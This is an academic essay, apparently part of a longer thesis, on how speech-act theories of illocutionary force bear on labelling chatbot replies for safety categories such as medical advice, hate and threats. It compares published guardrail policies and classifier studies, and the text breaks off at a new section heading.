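In *Your word against mine*, Lucy McDonald (2020) asks whose reading counts when a speaker means one thing and the hearer understands another. Her example is a burglary in London in 1952. A police officer had caught the teenager Derek Bentley on a warehouse roof and was telling his friend Christopher Craig to hand over a revolver. Bentley shouted "Let him have it, Chris!", and Craig opened fire, wounding that officer and then killing another. The trial turned partly on whether Bentley had incited Craig to shoot or told him to surrender the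 gun. The first reading prevailed, and Bentley was hanged. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 1998. McDonald admits that the example is imperfect, because on both readings Bentley was telling Craig to do something, and the doubt is about what.

### The speaker's intention

Intentionalists, who include Bach and Harnish, think the speaker settles what an utterance does, because its force comes from an intention the speaker expresses in making it. When a pharmacist advises a customer, she intends to advise him and intends him to recognise this, partly by seeing that she wants him to.

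Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker has to get through to a hearer to perform a speech act. Bach and Harnish think that expressing the intention is enough. William Alston agreed that no hearer is needed, since someone who calls for a towel and goes unheard has still asked for one. McDonald replies that saying the person "asked" probably describes only the words they uttered. Under what she calls the ratification theory, the speaker alone determines which act an utterance could be, and the hearer determines whether that act succeeds.

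The best argument for intentionalism is the way people correct themselves. A woman might say "Walk my dog" to a friend, meaning it as an order, and the friend might take it as a request and decline. If the friend later learns what the speaker meant, McDonald expects her to say that the speaker tried to give an order and failed, not that the speaker made a request. This prediction about ordinary judgments sounds right, though McDonald did not survey anyone to test it.

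Unsettled intentions cause more trouble. In *Reimagining Illocutionary Force*, McDonald (2021) imagines that Alex wants her colleague Zoe to fetch a coffee and does not care whether her words are an order or a request. Zoe takes them as a request, and Alex goes along with that. An intentionalist seems forced to say that Alex did both or neither, but most people would say she made a request. People who pass on health information are often in Alex's position. A nurse who tells a neighbour what people on warfarin usually take for a headache may never have decided whether she was advising him.

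### Convention

Conventionalists hold that an utterance has the force of a certain act if it meets the felicity conditions for that act. This explains ceremonies much better than intentionalism does, since a passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship does not name it, however sincerely he means to. Under conventionalism, a bystander can also check an utterance's force.

Everyday speech is harder for conventionalists because its procedures are loose and overlap. As Johnson points out in *Mansplaining and Illocutionary Force* (2020), conventions also change over time and differ between groups. She would make a suggestion differently to other philosophers than to her family. No rule of English determines whether "are usually told to" in Reply B reports a practice or recommends it. A particular setting might have such a rule. Regular callers to the Parkinson's UK helpline could come to hear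 "some people find" as the staff's way of advising, but users of a general chatbot have no shared history with it.

### The hearer's uptake

Under Austin's requirement of uptake, a hearer can make a speech act fail. Some later philosophers give the hearer more power. On what McDonald calls the constitution theory, the hearer's response can make an utterance a different act from the one the speaker intended.

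Quill Kukla (2014), in *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice*, defends a version of this theory. In one of Kukla's examples, a person asks a dinner companion, "Do you think we should get married?" This could be a proposal, the start of a talk about the future, a request for an opinion or a joke, and the speaker may find out which only when the companion laughs or gives a serious answer. In another example, Celia manages a factory floor and is entitled to give orders, but her male workers are so unused to women in authority that they hear her orders as requests, which they feel free to refuse. Kukla concludes that she has made requests, because speech acts have their force "only in virtue of the concrete social difference that they make". On this view, nobody fully controls the force of their own words. Kukla calls it discursive injustice when members of a disadvantaged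 group systematically can't perform acts they are entitled to perform, and their attempts turn into acts that weaken their position further.

The theory does capture Celia's problem. She has the right intention and job title, yet she cannot get workers to treat her words as orders. But her employer could presumably discipline a worker who refused, which suggests that she had given him an order.

In a much worse case, a woman says "no" to sex and her partner takes this for consent. If hearers can turn any utterance into any act, she has consented, which is absurd. McDonald therefore separates a strong version of the theory from a weak one, in which the hearer can only turn the utterance into a similar act. An order could become a request, but a greeting could not become a declaration of war. Rae Langton suggests that giving an order depends partly on how much authority the hearer grants the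 speaker, so a hearer who grants less may weaken the order into a request. Something similar could happen with Reply B if a user who trusts the chatbot as she would a doctor takes it as a recommendation, while a pharmacist reading over her shoulder takes it as a report.

McDonald rejects the weak version too. A person who promises something creates an obligation by communicating the intention to create one. A person who treads on someone's foot acquires an obligation to apologise, but not by exercising a power over what people owe each other. McDonald thinks that performing any illocutionary act means exercising such a power, and that nobody can exercise it by accident. This is persuasive for promises and consent but less so for informing and advising, where it seems natural to say "I suppose I was giving you advice, though I hadn't meant to."

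### Agreement between speaker and hearer

In her 2021 paper, McDonald proposes that speaker and hearer together settle an utterance's force. For example, an utterance is an order if the hearer shows that she has taken it as one and the speaker then shows that he accepts this. Neither has to say so outright. Hearers usually show how they have taken an utterance by responding suitably, and speakers usually accept by carrying on with the conversation.

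Suppose that Alex tries to order Zoe to bring her a coffee, and Zoe answers "Sorry, I can't right now!", as if Alex had made a request. If Alex says "That's okay", she has made a request. If she says "I wasn't asking", she has ruled that out, though Zoe can still deny that she has the authority to give orders. The speaker can therefore reject the hearer's interpretation but can't settle the matter alone. The theory handles Alex's undecided intentions well, because the agreement between her and Zoe settles what her utterance did when her intention could not. It also explains how both people know what has happened, since each has seen the other's reaction.

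Some utterances therefore have no force. If Zoe only nods, thinking she has agreed to a request, and Alex thinks she has accepted an order, McDonald says Alex has performed neither act. A speaker can also use the veto in bad faith, by giving an order and then insisting that "it was just a request". McDonald accepts that there was no order without agreement, but holds the speaker responsible for choosing words that made the hearer's reading reasonable. By the same reasoning, a company could not escape responsibility for Reply C by having its chatbot add "This is not medical advice".

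The hardest case for the theory is again a refusal of sex. Zoe says "no", her partner laughs and takes it as consent, and she is too frightened to correct him. They appear to have agreed that she consented. McDonald replies that an agreement counts only if both people take part freely. She recognises that this condition may leave many utterances without force, because few conversations are between equals, and suggests that it may be enough for both people to be sufficiently free.

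### One utterance, several forces

The theories discussed so far each treat an utterance as having one force. Johnson (2019), in *Investigating illocutionary monism*, questions the assumption that an utterance has at most one force, which she calls illocutionary monism. Monism is attractive because it is simple, and because people who do something with words usually seem to be doing one definite thing. But even Searle, whom she counts as a monist, gave an example in 1969 that is awkward for monism. A wife at a party says "It's really quite late". She is stating a fact, objecting to a guest who has just said how early it is, and suggesting to her husband that they go home.

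Sbisà (2013) argued that Austin's own distinctions already presuppose some plurality in speech acts. For illocutionary acts, she looked at how people respond. Tenchini reports in *Doing More Than One Thing in Saying* that Sbisà found plurality in utterances like "Can you reach the salt?", at least when the hearer responds to both the question and the request by saying "Yes" and passing the salt. She was more reluctant to find it in utterances that are merely ambiguous.

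Lewiński (2021), in *Illocutionary pluralism*, goes further and argues that a speaker can intentionally perform several recognisable acts with one utterance, none of them subordinate to the others. In his simplest example, Ann asks two friends at a picnic what the time is, and Barbara answers "Chris has a watch". Barbara is apologising to Ann for not being able to help and asking Chris to do so. Lewiński thinks this can happen with a single hearer too. A biologist who says "The ice is thin" to a colleague may be encouraging him to collect samples, because thin ice gives better data, and also warning him that he could fall through.

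Johnson's own view, which Lewiński calls relativism, is that an utterance's force varies with each person's reaction, whether or not the speaker intended that force. Suppose Martha says "The window is open" as a request, but George reacts as if it were a command and Penny as if it were a question. For Johnson, the utterance has all three forces. A force is fully successful only if the hearer's reaction matches the speaker's intention. One force may be morally, legally or practically better than the others, but that doesn't make it the only real one.

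A monist can explain many of these cases with older ideas. In Searle's account of indirect speech acts, someone who says "Can you pass me the salt?" makes a request by asking a question. Barbara could likewise be making a request by asserting something. The monist can also say that Martha made one request, or tried to, and that George's and Penny's reactions are later effects of what she said.

Lewiński answers that Searle's acts are performed by means of one another, whereas Barbara's apology and her request are not. This seems a good answer, because she intends both acts and both friends can recognise what she is doing. Johnson answers that if force required a match between intention and reaction, Martha's utterance would have no force when both hearers misread it. That is a problem for some monists but not for Bach and Harnish, who would say that Martha made a request and two people misunderstood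 her. Lewiński's cases are therefore harder for the monist to explain away than Johnson's.

The two kinds of plurality affect labels differently. If Reply A both informs the user and warns her, as Lewiński could say, then the answer to "Does this reply give a warning?" is yes, and an annotator goes wrong only by assuming that information cannot also be a warning. If Johnson is right, the same reply may be a warning to one user and mere information to another, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the user.

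### The annotator as overhearer

Most of the theories were not designed for annotators, who are neither the speaker nor the person addressed. McDonald explicitly assumes that the hearer is the person addressed and that all hearers interpret an utterance alike, and notes in a footnote that mixed reactions are a challenge for every theory. In guardrail labelling, the annotator is normally an overhearer, and mixed reactions are common.

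If the speaker's intention determines an utterance's force, the annotator has to infer something she can't observe. When two annotators disagree about whether a human speaker was advising, they can't both be right unless the speaker was undecided. If convention determines force, the annotator can judge it as well as anyone, as long as she knows the conventions of the setting and they are definite enough.

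On the constitution theory, she needs to know how the user reacted, and on McDonald's later theory she also needs to know whether the speaker accepted that reaction. A dataset of single replies contains neither fact. On both theories, a guardrail that screens a reply before the user sees it can only predict the reply's force, because the user hasn't reacted yet.

A relativist has to decide whether annotators belong to the audience. Johnson writes about the parties to a conversation, which would exclude them. The boundary is less clear online, where people constantly pass remarks on to new audiences. Chris Cousens argues in *Tweet Acts and Quote-Tweetable Acts* that an utterance that first performed one act can later perform several when people repost it with their own comments. In a case close to medical advice, Lewiński (2021) notes in *Speech Act Pluralism in Argumentative Polylogues* that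 reports could describe Donald Trump as having recommended bleach as a treatment for COVID-19, asked about it or joked about it. Lewiński distinguishes such cases from his own pluralism because the differences come from the people reporting the remark and may not be part of what the speaker intended.

Placing a reply in an annotation queue, unlike reposting it, does not put the words to a new use in front of new people, so it is hard to see how an annotator's reaction could give the reply a further force. Her label is better understood as a judgment about somebody else's conversation.

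### When a language model wrote the words

Another difficulty is that the warfarin replies may not have a speaker. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), the usual views in general discussions are that language models cannot genuinely perform speech acts, or that they can perform only assertions.

The simplest objection is that models have no intentions. Bender and Hanna describe machine text as looking like communication "but without any intent or thinking mind behind it" (quoted in Schlangen, 2025). If they are right, not even Reply C is advice on the intentionalist view.

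Almotahari (2025) makes a less direct objection in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to. This care is a kind of respect, and people owe respect to those who show it to them. But nobody owes a language model this kind of respect, so models are not cooperative speakers, and Almotahari concludes that they cannot assert. Almotahari infers what models are from what people owe them, so anyone who is unsure whether people owe models respect will be just as unsure of the conclusion.

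*AI assertion* sets two requirements for assertion, neither of which mentions intention. The system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Pre-trained models that have not been fine-tuned fail the first requirement. A parallel test for advice would require outputs that have the function of guiding users' choices, and a chatbot trained to help people could well pass that part. The sanction requirement is more difficult, because although a user can complain and a company can retrain the model, it is not obvious that either holds the chatbot to account.

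*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as a proxy that speaks for someone else, such as its developer, does not settle who is responsible for what it says. Responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) think that the idea that chatbots can make assertions deserves to be taken seriously, but that the objections to it are weighty.

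Perhaps the user's uptake is enough to settle what an utterance does. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) treats a model's outputs as simulations of human speech whose meaning depends on how human hearers take them. Users interpret these outputs by the conventions they apply to one another. On the constitution theory, a user who takes Reply C as advice and puts the ibuprofen away has thereby received advice. The weak version of the theory also requires the utterance to resemble the act that the hearer takes it for. Reply C meets this requirement, whereas a coin toss that someone treats as advice does not.

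McDonald's later theory also requires the speaker to accept the user's interpretation. A chatbot asked "So you're recommending paracetamol?" may answer "Yes", but it is unclear whether this counts as acceptance. McDonald's account gives an important role to what both sides believe, so applying it to a chatbot raises the dispute about machine minds again.

Cousens suggests basing force on what an utterance contributes to the "conversational score", David Lewis's term for a running record of where a conversation stands, rather than on intention or uptake. He thinks that anyone who accepts that models can perform speech acts must give up the usual requirement of intention, and may have to accept that people, too, can perform them unintentionally. After Reply C, for instance, the user can reasonably ask "Why do you recommend paracetamol?" It is less clear that she can ask this after Reply B,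 so the score does not remove the difficulty.

Policy writers can read "medical advice" as covering any reply that would be advice if a person had written it, even if philosophers still disagree. Most annotators probably understand the task this way already, but they have to imagine the person. Reply B sounds like a recommendation if they imagine a pharmacist and like a report if they imagine a journalist, and nothing in the text shows which to choose.

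### Hard to know, or indeterminate

It is easy to confuse the claim that an utterance's force is hard to know with the claim that it is indeterminate. On the first claim, the utterance has a definite force, but the annotator lacks the evidence to identify it. On the second, no single answer exists, even for someone with all the evidence. The theories support the two claims to different degrees.

| What fixes force | When is it hard to know? | When is there no single answer? |
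|---|---|---|
| The speaker's intention | Whenever the annotator has to guess the intention | When the speaker's intention is unsettled |
| Convention | When the annotator doesn't know the setting | When the utterance fits several procedures equally well |
| The hearer's uptake | When the annotator cannot see the reaction | Before the hearer has reacted |
| Agreement | When the annotator cannot see the later turns | Before the two agree, or if they never do |
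| Several intentions at once (Lewiński) | Whenever the annotator has to guess the intentions | When the speaker performs several acts, though each is definite |
| Each person's reaction (Johnson) | When the annotator cannot see the reactions | When people react differently |

Intentionalism gives the most support to the first claim and Johnson's relativism to the second. Every theory in the table, though, allows for some utterances without a single force. Which theory is right therefore affects how often force has no single right answer, but not the premise that this sometimes happens.

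When annotators disagree, more context can help show whether they lacked evidence or the case is indeterminate. If they agree after seeing the whole conversation, they probably lacked evidence before. If they still disagree, indeterminacy is more likely, although they may still be missing something or applying the policy differently. For Reply B, even the whole conversation might not be enough, because annotators still would not know whether to imagine the pharmacist or the journalist.

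## Safety categories defined by content, by force and by effect

The first premise of the argument about guardrail labels is that some safety categories depend on illocutionary force. One way to test this premise is to read companies' published policies and ask which feature of a reply would make it a violation. That feature may be the reply's content (what it mentions or describes), its force (such as advising, threatening or endorsing), or its likely effect on the user or other people.

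Four policies give a fair sample. Llama Guard 4 is a guardrail classifier that Meta released in April 2025. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* supplies definitions that developers can paste into the classifier's prompt and edit. AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, grades chatbots on twelve kinds of hazard. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) set out in *AILUMINATE* what the benchmark's annotators should accept and reject. Aegis 2.0 is the NVIDIA dataset whose definition of medical advice depends on the word "personalized". OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 restrict what customers may do with its models, so they cover people's conduct as well as the models' wording.

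| Category | Policy | What the wording rules out | Turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Llama Guard 4 | Depictions of nude adults, erotic descriptions | Content |
| Privacy | AILuminate | Sensitive, non-public details that could undermine someone's security | Mixed: content and effect |
| Defamation | Llama Guard 4 | False statements likely to injure a living person's reputation | Mixed: content and effect |
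| Weapons of mass destruction | Llama Guard 4 | Content that enables their creation | Effect |
| Violent crime | Llama Guard 4 | Content that enables, encourages or excuses it | Mixed: force and effect |
| Violence | Aegis 2.0 | Helping to plan it, encouraging it, vivid violent description | Mixed: all three |
| Suicide and self-harm | AILuminate | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing intentional self-harm | Mixed: force and effect |
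| Hate | AILuminate | Demeaning or dehumanising people for sensitive personal characteristics | Force |
| Hate | Llama Guard 4 | Content hateful towards such people, or that perpetuates stereotypes | Mixed: force and effect |
| Threats | OpenAI | Using the service for threats or intimidation | Force |
| Medical advice | Llama Guard 4 | Content that contains specialised medical advice | Force |
| Medical advice | AILuminate | Advice without a disclaimer | Mixed: force and content |
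| Medical advice | Aegis 2.0 | Personalised advice, false information, information usable for self-treatment | Mixed: all three |
| Medical advice | OpenAI | Tailored advice that requires a licence, with no licensed professional involved | Force, plus who takes part |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, "demean" could be read as describing an effect on the victim. But removing force from the table altogether would be hard to justify, and most of the rows are mixed.

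Much of the mixing comes from a few verbs that policy writers often list together. Enabling a crime means making it easier, as a chemist might by publishing a recipe that a poisoner later reads. That is an effect, whatever speech act the chemist performed in writing the recipe. Endorsing a crime means expressing approval of it, which is a matter of force. "Encourage" can refer to force, as when a coach shouts support to a runner, or to effect, as when a rival's injury makes her more hopeful without the rival saying anything.

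Changing one of these verbs can change the verdict. Meta's page prohibits content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" violent crime. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, which documents the same classifier, uses the wording "enable, encourage, or endorse". A reply explaining that a man stole bread because his children were hungry might excuse the theft without endorsing it, so it would break only Meta's version of the rule.

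A guard's prompt may also omit the verbs, because developers can give Llama Guard 4 bare category names, such as "Specialized Advice", in place of the definitions. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues compared the two approaches when they trained their own guards on Aegis 2.0, and found that full definitions did not consistently help. Averaged over four tests, F1 was 0.793 with definitions and 0.803 with only a long list of names. When the team added examples of refusals to the training data, the order reversed, with 0.812 for definitions and 0.808 for names. Definitions also raised the training time from 12 minutes to an hour per pass through the data. The team suspects that the underlying model can recognise a hazard from its topic and needs only to learn the nuances that make a text harmful. The tests scored only whether the guards separated safe from unsafe content, so they give little evidence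 of whether a guard can distinguish advice from information. The results do suggest that developers have little incentive to include the carefully worded definitions.

### Medical advice under three policies

The warfarin replies show how differently the policies treat the same words. Reply A states the bleeding risk, Reply B reports the usual practice, and Reply C tells the user what to do.

Llama Guard 4 has the shortest rule, which is that models should not produce specialised medical advice. Reply C is advice, but it is debatable whether it is specialised, since the NHS gives much the same guidance to the general public. The rule makes no exception for disclaimers. According to NVIDIA, Llama Guard's categories derive from the MLCommons taxonomy, yet under AILuminate a chatbot may give medical advice if it warns that the advice may be unreliable and suggests consulting a professional.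 If Reply C ended with "but this may be wrong, so check with your pharmacist", it would pass AILuminate but could still fail Llama Guard.

AILuminate's rule is less clear about replies A and B. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues describe unqualified advice as "statements that lack a disclaimer", and their example is a reply that gives the time, place or manner of voting. Telling someone when the polls close would ordinarily count as informing, so an annotator who followed this description would count all three warfarin replies as advice. But the guidance has annotators judge separately whether a reply contains advice and whether it contains a disclaimer, and an annotator who started there could decide that Reply A contains no advice. A third annotator might treat Reply A as its own disclaimer, because the acceptable disclaimers include any that "indicate that dangerous objects or activities carry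 risk", and Reply A does only that.

The Aegis definition has the most clauses, and two of them conflict over Reply A. The definition allows general information about medications but prohibits information people could use to treat themselves without consulting a professional. Almost any useful fact about a painkiller fits both descriptions. Another clause prohibits encouraging people to delay or forgo medical care. One sample violation breaks this clause because it recommends ibuprofen for a headache and mocks the idea of seeing a doctor, whether or not its imperative counts as personalised advice.

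Annotators can disagree about what counts as medical advice even if they agree on the pragmatics, because the policy may give them two tests that conflict. Clearer drafting could remove some of these conflicts, but it would not settle which speech act Reply B performs.

### What models made of health advice

Some researchers have left the category undefined and relied on people's ordinary sense of the word. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Be My Doctor! Recognizing Healthcare Advice In Large Language Models*, built HeAL, a test set for guards that have to catch health advice. They looked for words common in advice, such as "should", then searched three health websites and a set of Reddit posts for those words. They kept each matching sentence with the two sentences before and after it. Three proficient English speakers labelled the resulting 402 passages, 241 as health advice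 and 161 as something else.

Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the three agreed or what definition they used. Their search also favoured advice that contains typical advice words, because they wanted explicit advice. HeAL therefore probably has few passages like Reply B.

Even so, the models of the time made many mistakes. For each passage, the large models had to answer yes or no to whether it was health advice. GPT-4o was right on 81.6% of the passages and Llama 3 70B on 81.3%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 60%. These models are old and their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the kinds of mistake they made are still useful to examine. GPT-4o missed only 16 pieces of advice but wrongly flagged 58 other passages, more than a third of those the annotators had labelled as not advice. Llama 3 missed 42 and wrongly flagged 33. Used as guards, the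 two models would have treated users quite differently despite their nearly equal accuracy, and one plausible reason is that they drew the boundary of "advice" in different places.

Cheng and colleagues print four passages that every model got wrong:

- A website remarks that lips need as much attention as other skin and that breathing through the mouth can dry them. The annotators labelled it not advice.
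- A website tells people who have had awake brain surgery for epilepsy that they "generally should see improvements" in their seizures. The annotators labelled it not advice.
- A Reddit user describes feeling better on a different thyroid treatment, and adds that a reader who wants to switch should ask the doctor specifically. The annotators labelled it advice.
- A Reddit user reports that the adhesive in plasters irritated the skin less, and adds that this is "only a suggestion". The annotators labelled it advice.

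The models were fairly clearly wrong about three of these passages. In the epilepsy passage, "should" expresses an expectation about seizures and recommends nothing. At the end of the thyroid passage, the writer tells the reader what to ask for. The writer of the plaster passage even names the speech act, and Austin thought that this sort of explicit formula would prevent disputes about force. Only the passage about lips seems open to real dispute, because saying that something needs attention is very nearly recommending attention to it. People would therefore not necessarily disagree about a passage that every model gets wrong.

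The two Reddit passages are personal anecdotes, a type that Cheng and colleagues found especially tricky. Govindarajan, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already studied such anecdotes in *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice*, using two Reddit forums where people ask for advice. One person asked about being a parent with a history of depression, and a reply began "I took my meds the whole time." The writer doesn't explicitly recommend anything, but the story serves as advice in answer to that question. After a different question, the same story might only support advice that someone else had given. Govindarajan and colleagues therefore showed annotators the whole post as well as the replies. In a small hand-analysed sample, personal stories made up 16% of the advice sentences in the parenting forum and 6% in the general one.

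In one of their examples, by contrast, a commenter offers "a bit of female health advice" and then says that a late period is very normal. She calls it advice but recommends no action, so it is not advice in Searle's directive sense. Annotators will label it differently depending on whether they look for a recommended action or trust the speaker's own description.

That sentence also reveals a flaw in how Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller models they compared with GPT-4o. They added the data from both Reddit forums to the training set and labelled all of it "not health advice", reasoning that the forums are not about health. But one of the forums has a section on mental health, and its users and the parents regularly discuss medication, therapy and babies' diets. The smaller models may have learned from these examples that advice about antidepressants is not health advice.

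### A debate about vaccine adjuvants

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a newer method that uses debate between language models to create training data. Given a short description of a policy, one model writes an example meant to fall just on one side of the policy's boundary. A second model, the advocate, always defends the intended label, and two others act as judges. If both judges accept the label within two rounds of debate, the example enters the training set. Otherwise, the first model rewrites it in response to the objections.

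In one debate about health advice, a user had asked what a vaccine adjuvant is and how it works in flu vaccines. The reply explained that adjuvants strengthen the immune response and named some that manufacturers use. The first judge called this health advice "under a lenient judgment of borderline cases". The second found no recommendation or instruction in it. After the other judges gave their views, the first judge changed its vote, reasoning that health advice usually implies guidance on what to do.

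The disagreement is weaker evidence of a contested category than it looks, because Mazza and Levi had told one judge to favour catching violations and the other to be strict, which in effect assigned the two readings in advance. But the judges gave recognisable reasons. In a second debate, a user had asked about the types of infectious conjunctivitis and how they are treated, and the reply described the symptoms of each type without mentioning treatment. One judge held that this was health advice because it "can influence health decisions", such as how a reader interprets a watery eye. The other disagreed, and neither changed position in either round. The first judge was classifying the reply by its effect, whereas a judge who looks for recommendations is classifying by force.

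The remedy was to rewrite the reply. The new version omits the symptoms and keeps little more than the names of the three types, so both judges could accept it as information. This procedure is sensible if the aim is a clean training set, but it also removes the examples on which the two readings of the policy conflict, so a guard trained on the rest has no evidence about how to handle them.

The guards did well on examples that resembled their training data. Training raised the accuracy of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, from 91% to 99% on synthetic test items, and from 80% to 89% on 200 items from an existing dataset of human-labelled health texts. GPT-5-mini, which had written and judged the training examples, scored 73% on the same human-labelled items. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 85%, but with 200 items, an accuracy of 89% has a margin of error of about four points, so the small model's lead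 may be due to chance. The ten-point drop from synthetic to human-labelled items is harder to attribute to chance. The human-labelled texts differ in style, and they were not filtered to remove items on which two judges disagreed. Mazza and Levi do not separate the effects of these two differences.

### How the law tells advice from information

Regulators have drawn the same line. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports health professionals is not regulated as a medical device in the United States. Among other conditions, the software must provide recommendations, and the professional must be able to review the basis for them without relying primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted "recommendations" to exclude specific directives. A list of treatment options for a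 doctor to weigh could therefore qualify, but an instruction to give one particular drug could not.

In January 2026, the agency relaxed this by announcing that it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The change makes sense because the number of options is a poor guide to force. A pharmacist may have only one painkiller to suggest for an ordinary headache in someone on warfarin, but can still suggest it without telling the patient to take it.

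The condition about reviewing the basis is more useful for chatbots. Unlike Reply A, which gives the user a reason and no instruction, Reply C gives an instruction without a reason. By the FDA's reasoning, this is dangerous because the user has nothing to check the instruction against. However, a chatbot's users are mostly patients, and the exemption covers only software for health professionals, presumably because patients are less able to judge the reasons.

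American securities law instead distinguishes personal advice from published advice. Christopher Lowe went on publishing investment newsletters after the Securities and Exchange Commission had revoked his company's registration as an investment adviser, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court allowed him to continue. No one disputed that the newsletters recommended buying and selling, but they made the same recommendations to every subscriber, and Congress had exempted genuine publications from the rules for advisers. Those rules were for people who fit their advice to a particular client's needs.

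OpenAI's "tailored" and the Aegis team's "personalized" follow the same idea. *Lowe* shows that force alone may not be enough to put a statement in the regulated category, since even a plain recommendation can fall outside it if the speaker has no personal relationship with the reader. This distinction is hard to apply to chatbots because a reply such as C can be given in a personal setting but worded generally. A court might weigh the whole relationship between the company and its user, while an annotator usually sees only one exchange.

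### Quoting hateful language and using it

Hate speech raises a related problem, because a filter can miss what philosophers call the distinction between use and mention. Someone who calls refugees vermin uses the word to demean them. A historian who reports that a 1930s newspaper called refugees vermin only mentions it. A filter that looks for the insult will flag both texts, although the historian has demeaned nobody.

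In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Kristina Gligorić and colleagues tested whether language models can tell use from mention. The models often failed, and the mistake carried over into detecting hate speech and misinformation. Counterspeech, which answers hate or misinformation, often repeats what it objects to, and the models flagged people who were arguing against the harmful claim. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Models have improved a great deal since, so the size of the problem may have changed, but the study shows how a classifier fails when it responds to content in a category that depends on force.

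More recent policies try to state the distinction in advance. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues tell AILuminate's annotators that a chatbot may discuss hateful views for educational or documentary purposes if it portrays the victims respectfully. This condition requires more than mentioning insults rather than using them. A reply that attributes every insult to a historical source could still fail, for instance by piling up quotations with obvious enjoyment.

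The AILuminate guidance makes a similar exception for fiction. A chatbot should not encourage a user to rob a bank, but it may write a scene in which one robber urges another to do so, because the encouragement is from one character to another. If the scene contained a workable method for opening the vault, though, it would enable a real robbery as well as a manual would. Fiction and quotation change the force of the words but not the usefulness of the information, so a category that prohibits both encouraging and enabling needs two separate judgments about the same story.

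### Threats and encouragement of self-harm

Threats depend on force more than most categories do. In 1966 Robert Watts told a crowd in Washington that he would refuse the draft, and that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. A court convicted him of threatening the president, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969). The Court treated the remark as crude political exaggeration, partly because it was conditional and the listeners had laughed. A classifier that looked for a named victim, a weapon and a wish to shoot would have found all three in Watts's remark.

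The written definitions do not always fit threats well. AILuminate lists threats as an example of non-violent crime and prohibits replies that enable, encourage or endorse committing such a crime. This covers a chatbot that helps a user draft a blackmail letter. It does not obviously cover a chatbot that threatens the user, because making a threat is different from enabling, encouraging or endorsing one. An annotator would surely reject the reply anyway, but would have to stretch the wording. Aegis 2.0 avoids this problem by making "Threat" its own category. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues gave annotators "Off-course you want to hurt me!" as a sample for the "Needs Caution" label. Without context, that could be an accusation, a joke or a frightened reply to a threat.

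The AILuminate rule on self-harm combines force and effect. A reply may describe self-harm and give information about it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The rule covers only acts whose aim is harm. A chatbot may encourage smoking or extreme sports, for instance, because people do not take these up to hurt themselves. The annotator therefore has to judge the purpose of the act as well as the force of the reply.

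Suppose a user asks for the calories in some common foods. A plain list gives information without encouraging anything. If the user has just written that she is trying to eat as little as she can, the same list may help her to starve herself, and AILuminate counts disordered eating as self-harm. The guidance allows generic, widely known information unless the user shows malicious intent, and this user shows none because only she is at risk. An annotator who focuses on what the reply does will probably pass it, but one who considers how the user will use it may not. Adding a kind sentence about finding help would probably change both verdicts, although the user could still use the list in the same way.

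### Reading the categories as estimates of harm

Someone might object that annotators don't need to consider force, because companies run guardrails to prevent harm. On this view, "medical advice" is a convenient name for replies that could lead people to hurt themselves, and "encouraging violence" for replies that make violence more likely. Annotators should judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, rather than whether a sentence informs or recommends. Their disagreements would then be about facts that evidence could in principle settle.

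The objection is right for some categories. Llama Guard's rule about weapons of mass destruction prohibits content that enables their creation. The rule applies to the synthesis of a nerve agent whether a chatbot presents it as an instruction, a historical account or a warning. Explaining why a home address can be dangerous doesn't require speech act theory either.

It fits medical advice much less well. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues instruct annotators to consider only whether a reply gives advice and has a disclaimer, not whether the advice is accurate. A reply that told someone on warfarin to take as much ibuprofen as he liked would pass if it added that he should consult a professional, while correct advice without such a warning would fail. This would be absurd as an estimate of harm, but it is reasonable as a rule about what a chatbot may present itself as doing, and annotators can apply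 it without checking the medicine. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues write in the same document that their taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

A defender of the objection could answer that this only shows the rule is bad, and that a company should replace it with an honest estimate of harm. A company could do so, but annotators would find harm difficult to estimate because they know so little about the user. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 covers only hazards that arise directly from a single response, and excludes those that need a longer context or repeated interactions. Many of the facts that determine harm are in that longer context.

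Force would also matter again, as evidence of likely harm. If a firm instruction is more likely than a passing remark to make a worried user stop her medicine, anyone estimating the harm has to consider which one she received. But force would matter less than before, since two annotators could disagree about whether Reply B is a recommendation and still agree that it is unlikely to hurt anyone. This advantage is a good reason to consider asking about harm separately from force.

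But the resulting category would differ from what companies now call medical advice. All three warfarin replies steer the user away from a drug that could make her bleed, so an annotator who estimated harm would probably pass all three, including the one that most plainly gives advice.

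## How often annotators agree on clinical and toxicity labels

If some safety categories depend on force, and force sometimes has no single right answer, competent annotators who apply the same policy text should disagree on some items. Researchers have measured how often they do, mostly in medicine and mental health, where they can ask professionals as well as crowdworkers. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and much of that range comes from which questions, items and statistics the studies used.

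### Messages from users

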